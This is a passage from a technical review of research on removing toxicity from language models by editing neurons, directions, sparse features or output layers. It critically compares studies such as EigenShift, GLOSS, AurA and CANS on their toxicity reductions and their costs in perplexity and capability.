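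Raina and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, they compared each prompt's shift with the average shift, and most cosine similarities were well above 0.9. Subtracting the average shift nearly restored the model's original behaviour. These results do not necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues, because many small changes in neurons can add up to one consistent direction in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues had seen both the small changes and the consistent direction in GPT-2.

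However, an experiment by Sepahvand and colleagues suggests that a single direction does not always account for DPO's effect on toxicity. They found the average difference between the original and the DPO-trained model at each layer and removed that direction during generation. If DPO worked only through this direction, toxicity should have returned to about its original level. On GPT-2 Medium it rose from 0.224 to 0.315, well short of the original 0.513, and on Gemma-2B it rose only from 0.244 to 0.248. The training data may explain part of the disagreement, because Raina and colleagues used general preference data and Sepahvand and colleagues used toxicity pairs.

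Other work locates the relevant parts of the model differently. *Alignment may be localized*, a summary of a 2025 paper, reports that preference training in one model acted mostly through a few circuits in the middle layers. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) finds toxicity-related activity in both the attention and feed-forward parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mainly in layers 19 to 23. Yang and colleagues patched only feed-forward neurons, so changes in what the attention layers write directly to the residual stream could explain some of the missing effect on Llama and Gemma.

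Sepahvand and colleagues support the view that DPO's changes are diffuse. On a sample prompt, DPO changed GPT-2 Small's representations slightly across many tokens and layers. But the neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards or away from toxicity changed the most. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation that Yang and colleagues found, because a neuron's activation can change a lot without changing consistently in one direction.

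The cause of this diffuse pattern is uncertain. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both suspect the penalty for drifting from the original model, which would favour many tiny changes over a few large ones, but neither team tested this by training without the penalty. Results from REPO, a method proposed by Sepahvand and colleagues, give some reason to doubt this explanation. REPO trains the model to make its internal representations of toxic answers indistinguishable, token by token, from those of harmless ones, and it penalises KL divergence from the original model on the harmless answers. Its changes on the sample prompt were still concentrated in the deeper layers and almost entirely on the toxic tokens. The changes became diffuse again when Sepahvand and colleagues averaged the representations over short segments instead of comparing single tokens. Concentrated changes are therefore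 possible with a drift penalty, at least in a small model and when the penalty applies only to harmless text.

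## Whether toxicity sits in neurons, features or directions

The DPO experiments show how training changes a model, but not which parts of the original model produce toxic output. This matters for side effects, because editing any part also affects everything else that depends on it.

Researchers have proposed five answers:

- Toxicity sits mainly in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues identified value vectors in GPT-2 Medium that promote swear words and insults.
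- It sits in sparse features, which are directions that a separate network learns to extract from the residual stream.
- It is a single direction, as simple steering assumes.
- It takes several directions, perhaps one for profanity and another for threats.
- It has no particular location. Yang and colleagues found that DPO works through small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons.

Some of these answers are compatible, because many neurons can each contribute a small part of the same direction. In practice, the most useful description is the one that lets an intervention remove the most toxicity while changing the model's other behaviour the least.

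### Weak signals from single neurons

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, argue that single neurons are unreliable indicators of toxicity. They computed an AUROC for the neurons of four models on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. Between 11% and 23% of neurons scored above 0.5, AurA's threshold for an expert neuron, and only 4% to 9% scored above 0.55. They then scored whole layers by sorting each layer's representations into two clusters and checking how well the clusters matched the toxic and non-toxic labels. Layers averaged an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for neurons. On Chinese social media posts, the averages were 0.61 for layers and 0.57 for neurons.

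These results are only a weak objection to AurA, which barely changes neurons with an AUROC close to 0.5. The averages also don't show how high the best neurons score. Suau and colleagues found some with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9, compared with 0.63 for a whole layer.

In Shaik and colleagues' results, at least 77% of the neurons did not score above an AUROC of 0.5. This doesn't quite fit their comparison of the neurons to random classifiers, because neurons unrelated to toxicity would score above and below 0.5 about equally often. Most of the neurons apparently respond more strongly to the non-toxic comments. Comment length could be the cause, because a longer comment gives a neuron more chances to reach a high peak. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.2 separates toxic from non-toxic text as well as one with 0.8, but AurA ignores it.

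### Detecting toxic text and producing it

The more important objection from Shaik and colleagues is that a neuron that detects toxic text does not necessarily help produce it. Suppressing a neuron that only recognises insults would make the model worse at understanding toxic language without making its output less toxic. This is also one of the problems with AurA that CANS addresses.

Research on steering with sparse features supports the distinction, though it isn't about toxicity in particular. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature in the Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how well the text that activates the feature matches the words it seems to represent, and the output score measures how well the feature's effect on generated text matches those words. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores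 were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the topic.

Detecting toxicity and producing it are hard to separate because they usually occur together. According to *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), toxic prompts led Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 to produce toxic output with a probability above 98%, while non-toxic prompts generally led to non-toxic output. A neuron that only detects toxicity will therefore be active just before most toxic output and can look like a cause of it.

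### EigenShift: editing the output layer

EigenShift, the method that Shaik and colleagues propose, targets production by editing only the matrix $W$ that turns the final representation $h$ into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate directions:

$$Wh=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot h)\,u_i .$$

The product $v_i\cdot h$ measures how far the representation points along direction $i$. The number $\sigma_i$ is how strongly the matrix amplifies that direction, and the entries of $u_i$ are how much the direction adds to each token's score. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 directions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

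The method has five steps:

1. Let the model write text, and use a classifier to mark the toxic tokens.
2. Record $h$ just before each toxic token and just before non-toxic ones.
3. For each direction, subtract the average of $v_i\cdot h$ before non-toxic tokens from the average before toxic ones.
4. Choose the $k$ directions with the largest differences and multiply their $\sigma_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ below 1.
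5. Multiply everything back together to get a new output matrix of the same size.

Suppose a direction has $\sigma=2$, and $v\cdot h$ averages 3 before toxic tokens and 0.5 before others. The direction then contributes 6 units before toxic tokens and 1 unit before others. With $\alpha=0.5$, these fall to 3 and 0.5. EigenShift thus works by scaling, like AurA, but it scales directions of the final representation instead of neurons. It leaves the earlier layers unchanged, including any parts that detect toxicity.

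The ranking in step 4, at least as the paper states it, is flawed because the sign of each $v_i$ is arbitrary. Reversing both $v_i$ and $u_i$ leaves the matrix the same but turns a difference of 5 into −5, which moves the direction from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Ranking by the absolute value of the difference would solve this.

Shaik and colleagues compared EigenShift with their own implementations of Det-zero, Damp and AurA. On Llama-2-7B, Det-zero and Damp nearly eliminated toxicity, but Det-zero raised perplexity from 6 to 43,517 and Damp raised it to 742. Results with these settings are weak evidence about the two methods, since Suau and colleagues' tuned version of Det-zero had raised Llama-2's perplexity by less than 2 points. The comparison with AurA is more informative. The table gives the share of toxic output and the perplexity on Wikipedia.

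| Model | Unmodified | AurA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.13% / 6.23 | 3.59% / 19.30 | 4.71% / 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89% / 6.26 | 6.75% / 8.26 | 4.65% / 9.89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80% / 22.14 | 8.10% / 20.64 | 8.01% / 21.97 |
| MPT-7B | 11.13% / 6.80 | 2.83% / 7.66 | 2.33% / 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74% / 8.99 | 2.91% / 10.29 | 3.24% / 9.33 |

EigenShift has both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than AurA only on MPT-7B. On the other four models, each method is better on one measure. To combine the measures, Shaik and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the relative fall in toxicity and $1/(1+|P|)$, where $P$ is the relative change in perplexity. EigenShift scores higher on every model except MPT-7B, where the paper gives AurA 94% and EigenShift 88%. But that AurA score uses a 99.75% fall in toxicity, apparently because fractions and percentages were mixed up. The raw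 rates give AurA a fall of 75% and a score of 81%, so EigenShift scores higher on all five models.

This lead depends partly on a weak version of AurA, which tripled Llama-2's perplexity in this test. Suau and colleagues had measured a rise of only a third.

The results also raise doubts about whether EigenShift isolates toxicity. The Llama-2 figures come from setting $\alpha$ to 0 for 1,024 directions, which deletes a quarter of the final representation. Toxicity was 9.21% after deleting 410 directions and 9.42% after deleting five. Even scaling five directions by 0.9, which had no measurable effect on perplexity, gave 9.28%. The first drop, from 11.13% to about 9.4%, therefore looks more like a difference between test runs than an effect of the edit. If so, the edit reduced toxicity by about half, not the reported 58%, and nearly all of the reduction came after the first 410 directions.

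This doesn't rule out a single toxicity direction. The directions $v_i$ come from the output matrix alone, so a toxicity direction could be a mixture of hundreds of them. Deleting 1,024 random directions would show how much the choice of directions matters, as damping random neurons did for AurA.

EigenShift also works on a larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, where it reduced toxicity from 11.2% to 5.5% and raised perplexity only from 4.49 to 4.70. This shows that editing the output layer can reduce toxicity, but not that toxicity originates there, because every word the model writes passes through this layer and almost any behaviour could be edited there.

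### Early layers or late layers

In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (May 2026), Himanshu Beniwal and Mayank Singh used two methods to locate toxicity in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They conclude that early feed-forward layers encode a disproportionate share of it.

The first method, Meow2X, averages each layer's activations separately over 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts, then scores the layer by the sum of the absolute differences between the two averages. It scales down the output of the highest-scoring layers during generation. Beniwal and Singh tested three scaling rules on attention, feed-forward layers and both together, using five models and two datasets, for a total of 90 configurations.

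The second method, TRNE, uses gradients. It measures how strongly each layer's activations affect the model's certainty about the next token, and selects the layers where this effect is larger for toxic text than for neutral text. It then edits the output matrix $W$ of each selected layer:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\alpha\,\frac{\delta\,\mu_T^{\top}}{\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mu_T$ is the average input to the matrix on toxic text, and $\delta$ is the difference between the toxic and neutral averages, converted to the size of the output where necessary. An input equal to $\mu_T$ has its output shifted by $-\alpha\delta$, while an input at right angles to $\mu_T$ is unaffected.

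Representations of neutral text are unlikely to be at right angles to those of toxic text, so TRNE probably shifts neutral inputs too, although Beniwal and Singh describe them as unaffected. One of their datasets, ParaDetox, pairs toxic sentences with polite paraphrases, so the average representations of the two should be similar. If these averages had the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the average neutral input would receive 90% of the shift, and TRNE would be close to unconditional steering.

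The layers linked to toxicity vary between models, and they are early feed-forward layers in only some of them. Meow2X found the largest differences in feed-forward layers 1 to 5 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Gemma-2-2B, they were in early feed-forward and attention layers and in late attention layers. TRNE selected early layers in TinyLlama but layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B.

The measurements may also exaggerate some layers' role in toxicity. A layer with activations ten times as large gets a Meow2X score ten times as high, even if it separates toxic from neutral text no better. Meow2X records how the model processes a prompt, and TRNE records what affects the model's certainty about the next word. Neither method takes into account whether that word is toxic.

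Editing the selected layers provides a more direct test. Across models, scaling reduced toxicity by an average of 25%. With TRNE, editing feed-forward layers lowered the share of output that the PolyGuard classifier flagged by 6.4 points on TinyLlama and 5.6 points on Llama-3.2-3B, while editing attention layers raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. But when the output was scored with a second classifier, LlamaGuard, editing attention improved it. Beniwal and Singh attribute the difference to PolyGuard also penalising refusals. The evidence that feed-forward layers matter more than attention therefore depends partly on the classifier.

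They also report that the two milder scaling rules reliably avoid large increases in perplexity, but one of these rules raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on ParaDetox from 13.56 to 139.30. The unmodified Gemma model's perplexity on the same dataset ranged from 7.65 to 32.46 across configurations, so smaller changes mean little.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO reduced toxicity most in late layers, with almost no net change in roughly the first ten. They caution that this pattern may partly reflect their measure, which uses a toxicity direction from the final layer. An early layer could carry information about toxicity in another direction, and this measure would miss it.

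| Study | What it measures | Where the signal is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Beniwal and Singh, Meow2X | Activations while reading toxic and neutral text | Early feed-forward layers in Qwen2.5; early layers and late attention in Gemma |
| Beniwal and Singh, TRNE | Influence on certainty about the next token | Early layers in TinyLlama; layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B |
| Shaik and colleagues | How well layers separate toxic from non-toxic text | 60% to 80% of the way through decoder models |
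| Yang and colleagues | DPO's changes along a final-layer direction while writing | Late layers |

These results could all be correct if the layers do different jobs. The first layers mostly represent which words are present, and the paired sentences in ParaDetox differ mainly in their toxic words, so we should expect a large difference in those layers. Later layers could combine the words into an assessment of the whole text, and the last layers could determine the output. This would explain why the layers that detect toxicity differ from those where DPO changes the output. But it doesn't explain the late layers in Llama-3.2-3B, and nobody has compared all four measures on the same model.

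A direct test would separate components that detect toxicity in the prompt from those that produce it in the output. Researchers could record activations for toxic prompts with civil continuations and for harmless prompts with toxic continuations. Components that detect toxicity should respond to the toxic prompts, and components that produce it should be active just before the toxic words in the continuations. Researchers could then suppress each group to see whether doing so has the expected effect.

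### Several directions shared across layers

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, argue that toxicity lies in several directions shared by many layers. They first tested whether it sits in a few neurons by silencing the 500 neurons with the most toxic value vectors. This lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 on Qwen3-0.6B. They conclude that the remaining neurons can still combine to produce toxic output. For example, one value vector in Qwen3 promotes harmless word fragments when its neuron's activation is positive and swear words when the activation is negative.

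Their method, GLOSS, removes a set of directions in four steps:

1. Run 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, and find the main directions along which each feed-forward layer's outputs differ.
2. Translate each direction into the words it promotes most, and score it by the share of them on a list of bad words.
3. Pool the high-scoring directions from all layers and reduce them to a few perpendicular directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$.
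4. Remove these directions from everything the edited feed-forward layers write:

$$W_{\text{clean}}=\Big(I-\sum_{j=1}^{r}v_jv_j^{\top}\Big)W .$$

If a layer's output is (3, 4) and the toxic direction is (1, 0), editing the layer to remove that direction changes its output to (0, 4). Unlike steering, this edit can't push the output past zero, but it also removes any harmless content that lies along the same direction.

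GLOSS reduced the average toxicity score by 43–54% on four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 0.427 to 0.245, and perplexity rose from 9.71 to 11.16. ProFS, an older method that finds separate directions for each layer, had a toxicity score of 0.296 and a perplexity of 11.59.

Duan and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. On Llama, this raised perplexity to 12.57 but left toxicity almost unchanged at 0.413. This is good evidence that the chosen directions matter.

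The evidence that layers share these directions is weaker. Duan and colleagues added a toxic direction from a middle layer to average activations from early and late layers, then translated the results into words, and the top words became toxic. But they added the direction at a strength of 100 in Qwen3 and translated every layer with the same output matrix. A strong enough direction that promotes swear words will do so after almost any layer, even if that layer doesn't normally use it. The advantage over ProFS is better evidence of sharing, though filtering with the bad-word list also contributed to that advantage. Without the filter, toxicity on Llama was 0.305.

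The bad-word list also limits what GLOSS can show about toxicity. GLOSS uses the list to select directions that promote recognisable profanity, so the model could represent politely worded contempt elsewhere.

### Sparse features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to deal with polysemantic neurons. One explanation for such neurons is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept has to share neurons with others. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small network trained to rebuild the residual stream $x$ from a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

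$$h(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad x\approx\sum_f h_f(x)\,d_f+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each entry $h_f$ is the activation of one feature, and $d_f$ is the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream. Only a few features are active at each token, so researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to detoxify GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They fed each model a sequence of profane and derogatory terms, noted which features responded most, and discarded those whose descriptions seemed irrelevant. This left three to eight features per layer.

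They then either set the features to zero or steered against them at three levels of aggressiveness. Constant steering subtracts one feature's direction at every token. Per-input steering subtracts a direction throughout a text, but only if at least one token activates a toxic feature beyond a threshold. Per-token steering acts only on the tokens that exceed the threshold. The strength ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 times the feature's highest recorded activation.

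At high strengths, steering reduced toxicity by up to 20% more than competing methods, including DPO and ProFS. Constant steering lowered Gemma's toxicity score to 0.11, and the text remained about as fluent as before. On GPT-2 Small, toxicity fell almost to zero, but nearly all the output was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, so the near-zero score is weak evidence of detoxification. Conditional steering kept more of GPT-2's output at least partly fluent but reduced toxicity less.

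Scores on seven standard benchmarks changed little even at the highest strength. The largest drops were about 6% on one test for GPT-2 and 2% on another for Gemma. These tests mostly measure which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can keep its score even if it cannot write a coherent sentence.

The steered model also kept its knowledge of toxic language. When Goyal and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of swear words and the harm of slurs, it answered much as before but censored or altered some of the words. They judged these answers by hand, but the result fits the idea that steering can change a model's use of toxic language without removing its ability to recognise it.

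It is less clear whether toxicity sits in these features. Setting them to zero lowered the toxicity score by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma, far less than steering did. If the features contained most of the toxicity, setting them to zero should have removed most of it. Steering subtracts much more than a feature's current activation. If a feature has a maximum activation of 10 and is currently at 4, setting it to zero removes 4 units, whereas steering at strength 2.5 subtracts 25. Steering can therefore reduce toxicity by pushing the model far in the opposite direction, even if the feature carries only a small part of the toxicity.

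The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. In a larger one, a single feature often splits into several narrower ones. For example, a feature for words beginning with L may split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Goyal and colleagues compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Gemma. Steering with the best feature from the larger one left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the best feature from the smaller one. The gap shrank to 0.01 when they added up the directions of all the toxic features in the larger autoencoder.

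This suggests that the combined direction matters more than any one feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) provides similar evidence. Across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice, and features close to the direction found by a linear classifier tended to steer about equally well.

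### What polysemantic neurons imply

Polysemantic neurons are the most serious problem for the claim that toxicity sits in a few neurons. One of the value vectors that Duan and colleagues classify as toxic promotes "albums" and "peaked" as well as swear words. Yang and colleagues criticise Lee and colleagues for assuming that each neuron has a single meaning. Methods that scale neurons can still work, as AurA and CANS do, but they have to make many small changes or estimate each neuron's other functions.

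Sparse autoencoders are used because neurons are polysemantic. They help only if their features are less polysemantic than the neurons, and because of feature splitting, even a feature specific to one concept may cover only part of it. A direction can be specific to one concept even if every neuron that writes it is polysemantic, because the neurons' unrelated contributions can cancel out. However, if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so removing a toxic direction will also remove a little of something else. If toxicity is spread across the whole network, polysemantic neurons are to be expected, and no small edit can avoid side effects entirely.

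The best way to decide between the claims would be to remove each candidate from the same model, with each edit changing the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same amount, measured for example by KL divergence. The edit should only return activations to their normal values on harmless text, since pushing them further can reduce toxicity even if the edited component isn't where the toxicity sits. If a few neurons or features hold most of the toxicity, removing them should eliminate most toxic output. If it lies in several directions, only removing all of them together should do so. If it is spread across the network, most toxic output should remain after any small edit.

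Existing results suggest that toxicity sits in several directions rather than in a few neurons or features, although the studies used different models and didn't compare methods at equal levels of side effects. Silencing 500 neurons or a handful of features achieved little, whereas GLOSS removed about half of the measured toxicity. Removing random directions did not have this effect. The remaining toxicity may be spread across the network or lie in directions that a list of bad words can't identify.

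## What detoxification costs in fluency and general ability

Edits that remove toxicity almost always change something else about the model. The size of that change is easiest to judge when one study runs the same tests on several methods applied to the same model. In three such comparisons, most methods raised perplexity by less than 10% or lowered scores on ability tests by less than two points. The studies differ on which method removes the most toxicity for losses of this size. In one, suppressing neurons works far better than steering, but in the other two, most steering methods remove more toxicity than neuron suppression.

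### Fine-tuning, steering and neuron scaling on two models

Wu and colleagues compared CANS with seven other methods on the base model Llama-2-7B and on Qwen3-4B, which has been trained to follow instructions. The table gives results for the main methods. The toxic rate is the percentage of 600 prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25, and capability is the average score on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. "Uniform scaling" is a simplified version of CANS that turns down the 8,000 neurons with the strongest gradients, all by the same factor.

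| Method | Llama-2-7B: toxic rate | Llama-2-7B: capability | Qwen3-4B: toxic rate | Qwen3-4B: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.33 | 36.48 | 19.17 | 74.48 |
| SFT | 17.83 | 34.64 | 4.50 | 73.91 |
| CAA | 34.50 | 35.43 | 19.50 | 75.04 |
| AurA | 21.50 | 35.22 | 10.83 | 73.00 |
| Uniform scaling | 17.00 | 36.15 | 4.33 | 72.77 |
| CANS | 16.50 | 37.89 | 1.00 | 74.96 |

CANS has the lowest toxic rate on both models, with no loss of capability. On Llama-2-7B, however, its lead in toxicity is tiny, with toxic continuations for 99 of the 600 prompts, against 102 for uniform scaling and 107 for SFT. The capability scores differ more, but each has a sampling error of about one point, so only the 3.3-point gap between CANS and SFT is reasonably convincing. On Qwen3-4B, CANS is clearly less toxic than SFT, with toxic continuations for 6 prompts against 27, but their capability scores are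 only about a point apart.

CANS also raised Llama-2-7B's capability score by 1.4 points, but this is probably noise. H-Neurons, a method designed to reduce false answers, raised Qwen3-4B's score by 1.5 points at a setting that had no effect on toxicity.

The comparison put SFT at a disadvantage to CANS. For SFT, Wu and colleagues trained the model on 500 non-toxic continuations, with no ordinary text and no penalty for drifting from the original model. CANS estimates its side effects using Wikipedia passages, which are ordinary text like the kettle sentence in the first section's toy model.

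Wu and colleagues also stopped SFT once it fell below CANS in either capability or toxic rate. The untreated Llama-2-7B already scored 1.4 points below CANS in capability, so SFT was almost certain to stop early. It ended at the first checkpoint, after three passes through the data, compared with 30 on Qwen3-4B. Longer training might have lowered both toxicity and capability, so the Llama-2 result doesn't show the best that SFT can do. SFT still halved the toxic rate, a much larger effect than Sepahvand and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on non-toxic answers.

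The three remaining methods, all designed for behaviours other than toxicity, reduced it little, with lowest toxic rates on Llama-2-7B between 32% and 36%. One of them, DAP (dynamic activation patching), is the closest to DPO of the methods compared. During generation, it copies the activations of 5% of the neurons from a DPO-trained version into the original model. This lowered the toxic rate only to 35.67%, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that copying a limited set of neurons reproduces little of DPO's effect. The DPO training itself may also have been weak, since it adjusted only one multiplier per neuron.

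H-Neurons provides the clearest evidence that the number of neurons edited is a poor guide to how much the edit damages the model. When Wu and colleagues used it to silence 125 of Llama-2-7B's 352,000 neurons, capability fell by 14.7 points and the toxic rate by only one point. CANS adjusted all the neurons, most of them slightly, and did no measurable damage.

### Changing three behaviours in a row

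Developers often want to change several behaviours, and the losses in capability can add up. Wu and colleagues therefore compared CANS with SFT by applying each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three stages, first to reduce false answers, then toxicity and finally compliance with harmful requests. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one. Over the whole sequence, the model lost less capability with CANS than with SFT, with similar or better results on the target behaviours.

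Wu and colleagues again tested the two methods under different conditions. For CANS, they collected new examples from the current model and recomputed the gradients before each stage, but kept the original estimates of side effects. For SFT, they used examples from the unmodified model throughout, which may have suited the later stages less well. They also tested only one model and one order of behaviours. The experiment suggests that neuron edits can be combined without much damage, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning must accumulate more damage.

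### A safety score of zero from a broken model

AurA's rule reduced the share of successful harmful requests to zero on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only by destroying most of the model's abilities. On Qwen3-4B, it also reduced the share to 0%, the best result of any method, but the average capability score fell from 74.48 to 13.88. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would contribute about 8 points to that average, so the models had lost nearly everything the tests measure, which is why they could no longer help with harmful requests.

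The example texts probably explain the collapse. Toxic and harmless comments have a lot in common, but a refusal and a compliant answer differ in almost every sentence. As a result, many more neurons respond differently to the two, and AurA dampens all of them.

CAA's result on the same task is misleading in the other direction. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none of the four strengths that Wu and colleagues tried brought the success rate below its original 14.00%. They report each steering method at the strength that gave the lowest success rate. For CAA that was the highest strength, with a success rate of 14.75% and a capability of 60.23. The 8.6-point drop in capability therefore comes from a setting that nobody would have a reason to use, since it didn't reduce the success rate.

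### Steering methods under a limit on perplexity

Rodríguez and colleagues used a stricter reporting rule. For each method with an adjustable strength, they chose the least toxic setting that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than one point. They had Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured the share of toxic continuations, averaged over five runs. The table gives this share, Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy. "Mean shift" is the version of Linear-AcT that shifts activations without rescaling them.

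| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% / 13.98 / 53.1 | 5.80% / 9.06 / 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 3.96% / 14.69 / 53.0 | 5.57% / 9.71 / 65.5 |
| AurA | 2.12% / 14.18 / 53.0 | 1.90% / 9.52 / 65.5 |
| ITI | 0.74% / 14.90 / 52.6 | 1.60% / 9.48 / 64.7 |
| Mean shift | 0.54% / 14.21 / 51.6 | 1.38% / 9.56 / 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% / 14.79 / 51.3 | 1.35% / 9.56 / 64.5 |

Every steering method except ActAdd removed more toxicity than AurA. On Gemma-2-2B, Linear-AcT removed 87% of toxic continuations and AurA removed 49%. The gap was much smaller on Llama-3-8B, where they removed 77% and 67%. AurA had practically no effect on MMLU accuracy, whereas Linear-AcT lowered it by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

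The mean shift and AurA can be compared fairly directly on Gemma because they raised perplexity by almost the same amount, 0.23 and 0.21. The mean shift left a quarter as many toxic continuations as AurA, but MMLU accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

Wikipedia perplexity also doesn't capture a change in the text that the models write. Rodríguez and colleagues had Mistral-7B score the continuations. The perplexity of Gemma's continuations rose by 5% with AurA, 11% with ITI, 14% with the mean shift and 20% with Linear-AcT. The mean shift had raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 2%. Some of the rise in the continuations' perplexity occurs because an insult is often the most predictable response to an abusive prompt, so a civil continuation gets a higher perplexity from Mistral-7B even if it is well written. Perplexity alone can't separate this effect from a real loss of fluency.

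### PID steering and CHaRS

Nguyen and colleagues followed the same protocol to test PID steering, which corrects gaps that persist across layers. They averaged over ten runs and added CAA to the comparison. Their table reports toxicity, Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy as follows:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.20% / 14.60 / 51.7 | 1.82% / 9.40 / 64.3 |
| Mean shift | 0.68% / 14.92 / 51.8 | 1.21% / 9.83 / 64.2 |
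| Linear-AcT | 1.00% / 14.98 / 51.5 | 1.68% / 9.48 / 64.5 |
| PID steering | 0.51% / 15.22 / 51.3 | 0.72% / 9.56 / 64.5 |

PID steering had the lowest toxicity on both models, but on Gemma it raised perplexity by 1.24 points, which would have exceeded Rodríguez and colleagues' limit. Linear-AcT had higher toxicity in this test than in the original paper, where it reached 0.56% on Gemma and 1.35% on Llama.

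PID steering's advantage on Gemma disappears when it is compared with the original results. Rodríguez and colleagues' mean shift reduced toxicity to 0.54%, compared with 0.51% for PID steering, a difference of less than one continuation in 1,000. The mean shift also raised perplexity by a fifth as much. On Llama, PID steering still has about half the toxicity of the original Linear-AcT, at the same perplexity and MMLU accuracy. That advantage is probably real, although the results varied considerably between runs.

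Abdullaev and colleagues report a similar improvement for CHaRS, which blends several steering vectors according to the input. Applied layer by layer, it produced less toxic text than earlier methods of this kind, with no worse perplexity or performance on other tasks. A simplified version that keeps only the main differences between the vectors also did better than the earlier methods. These findings are not fully independent of the PID results, since Tan Nguyen is an author of both papers.

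### Why the studies rank methods differently

The two studies rank AurA and CAA in opposite order. In Wu and colleagues' tests, AurA reduced toxicity substantially on both models, while CAA hardly reduced it. In Nguyen and colleagues' table, CAA did clearly better than AurA on Gemma (1.20% against 2.12%) and slightly better on Llama (1.82% against 1.90%). The classifier can't explain this reversal because both studies used the same RoBERTa model. Both also took their test prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

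A more likely reason is that "CAA" refers to two different implementations. Wu and colleagues turned pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations into multiple-choice questions, as in the original CAA method. They measured the difference in activations at the answer and added it as a vector at a single layer. Nguyen and colleagues describe CAA as the difference between average activations on two datasets. The multiple-choice vector may reflect how the model chooses an answer more than how it writes, especially in a base model like Llama-2-7B.

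CAA in Wu and colleagues' test was too weak to show what effective steering does to capability. At the highest strength they tried, Qwen3-4B's toxic rate was 19.50% and its capability score was 75.04, both close to the original values. Stronger settings might have reduced toxicity, damaged the model or done both.

A method can also look worse when a rival team tests it as a baseline than it did in its inventors' own tests, as AurA did when Shaik and colleagues tested it. Reusing published numbers avoids this problem, but any small difference in test conditions could then look like a difference between methods. Nguyen and colleagues apparently took their toxicity figures for ActAdd, AurA and ITI from Rodríguez and colleagues, since the figures match to the last digit, including the variation between runs. Their table therefore combines old results with new ones.

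#### The choice of operating point

Wu and colleagues report the result with the lowest toxicity, so a trivial difference can determine which result they report. They ran AurA on Llama-2-7B with two sets of examples. Their own examples left 129 toxic prompts and a capability of 35.22, while AurA's original Jigsaw sentences left 130 toxic prompts and a capability of 37.53. The main table gives the first result because it has one fewer toxic prompt. AurA therefore appears to reduce capability by 1.3 points, although it caused no reduction with its original examples.

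The limit set on losses in fluency and general ability can affect the comparison just as much. A one-point rise in perplexity is 7% of Gemma's original value but 11% of Llama's, so the same absolute limit is looser for Llama. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use relative limits of 5% on perplexity and 3% on MMLU accuracy. Of the settings in Rodríguez and colleagues' table, only AurA and the mean shift would meet both limits on Gemma, and only ITI would on Llama. The other methods could probably meet them at lower strengths, but the best method might then be different.

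#### Example data, classifiers and models

Training examples from the same source as the test can favour a method. For their main comparison, Wu and colleagues took both their examples and their test prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, although no prompt appears in both sets. AurA gained little from this. When its examples came from Jigsaw instead, its toxic rate was almost the same on Llama-2-7B and slightly lower on Qwen3-4B (10.83% against 12.00%). It is unknown whether CANS benefits more, because all its toxic examples came from RealToxicityPrompts.

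Wu and colleagues also used test data to tune some methods. They chose CAA's layer using 100 of the test prompts, which should have helped CAA, and they chose the reported strength of each adjustable steering method by its result on the test. The second practice favours methods with more settings to choose from. The effect is small compared with a difference as large as the one between CANS and AurA on Qwen3-4B, but it could change which method scores better when the difference is as small as the one between CANS and uniform scaling on Llama-2-7B.

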